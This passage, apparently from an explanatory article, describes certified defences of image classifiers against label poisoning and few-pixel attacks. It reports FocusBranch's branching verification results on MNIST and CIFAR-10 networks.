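*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies a related defence, which divides the training examples among the models to protect against false labels. The usual certificate assumes that one false label can flip a model's vote. The paper instead calculates how many each model can withstand, and finds that a few robust models can give a stronger guarantee than many weak ones. A similar calculation for altered features might reduce the number of blocks a classifier needs.

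### Certificates without a vote

An ordinary network can also be certified without dividing its input. The difficulty is the number of possible attacks, since an MNIST digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking them one by one. It approximates the network with linear functions, for which it can find the most damaging pixels by sorting their contributions, much as FDROP's adversary does. If the correct answer still wins, it has ruled out all the attacks at once. If the result is inconclusive, the software divides the attacks into smaller groups, such as those that include a particular pixel, and tries again. An exact but slow solver handles the remaining cases.

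At five pixels, this certified 87.2% of eligible images for fully connected networks and 85.9% for convolutional networks. An image was eligible if the network classified it correctly and no successful attack on it was already known. Across nine MNIST networks, it certified 64% of all tested images at five pixels and 38% at six. The typical certificate was therefore about five pixels, compared with eight to 12 for the voting methods.

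In return, the networks keep their full accuracy, and they classified 94% to 100% of digits correctly in these tests. The proofs are slow, though. Successful proofs at five pixels took an average of 75 seconds for the first kind of network and 151 seconds for the second. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested only ten images, at three pixels, and certified four of the five that were eligible.

New attacks that alter only a few pixels continue to appear, including one in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026). Such attacks can show that a defence without a certificate is weaker than earlier tests suggested. They cannot change a prediction that has a valid certificate if they alter no more pixels than the certificate covers.
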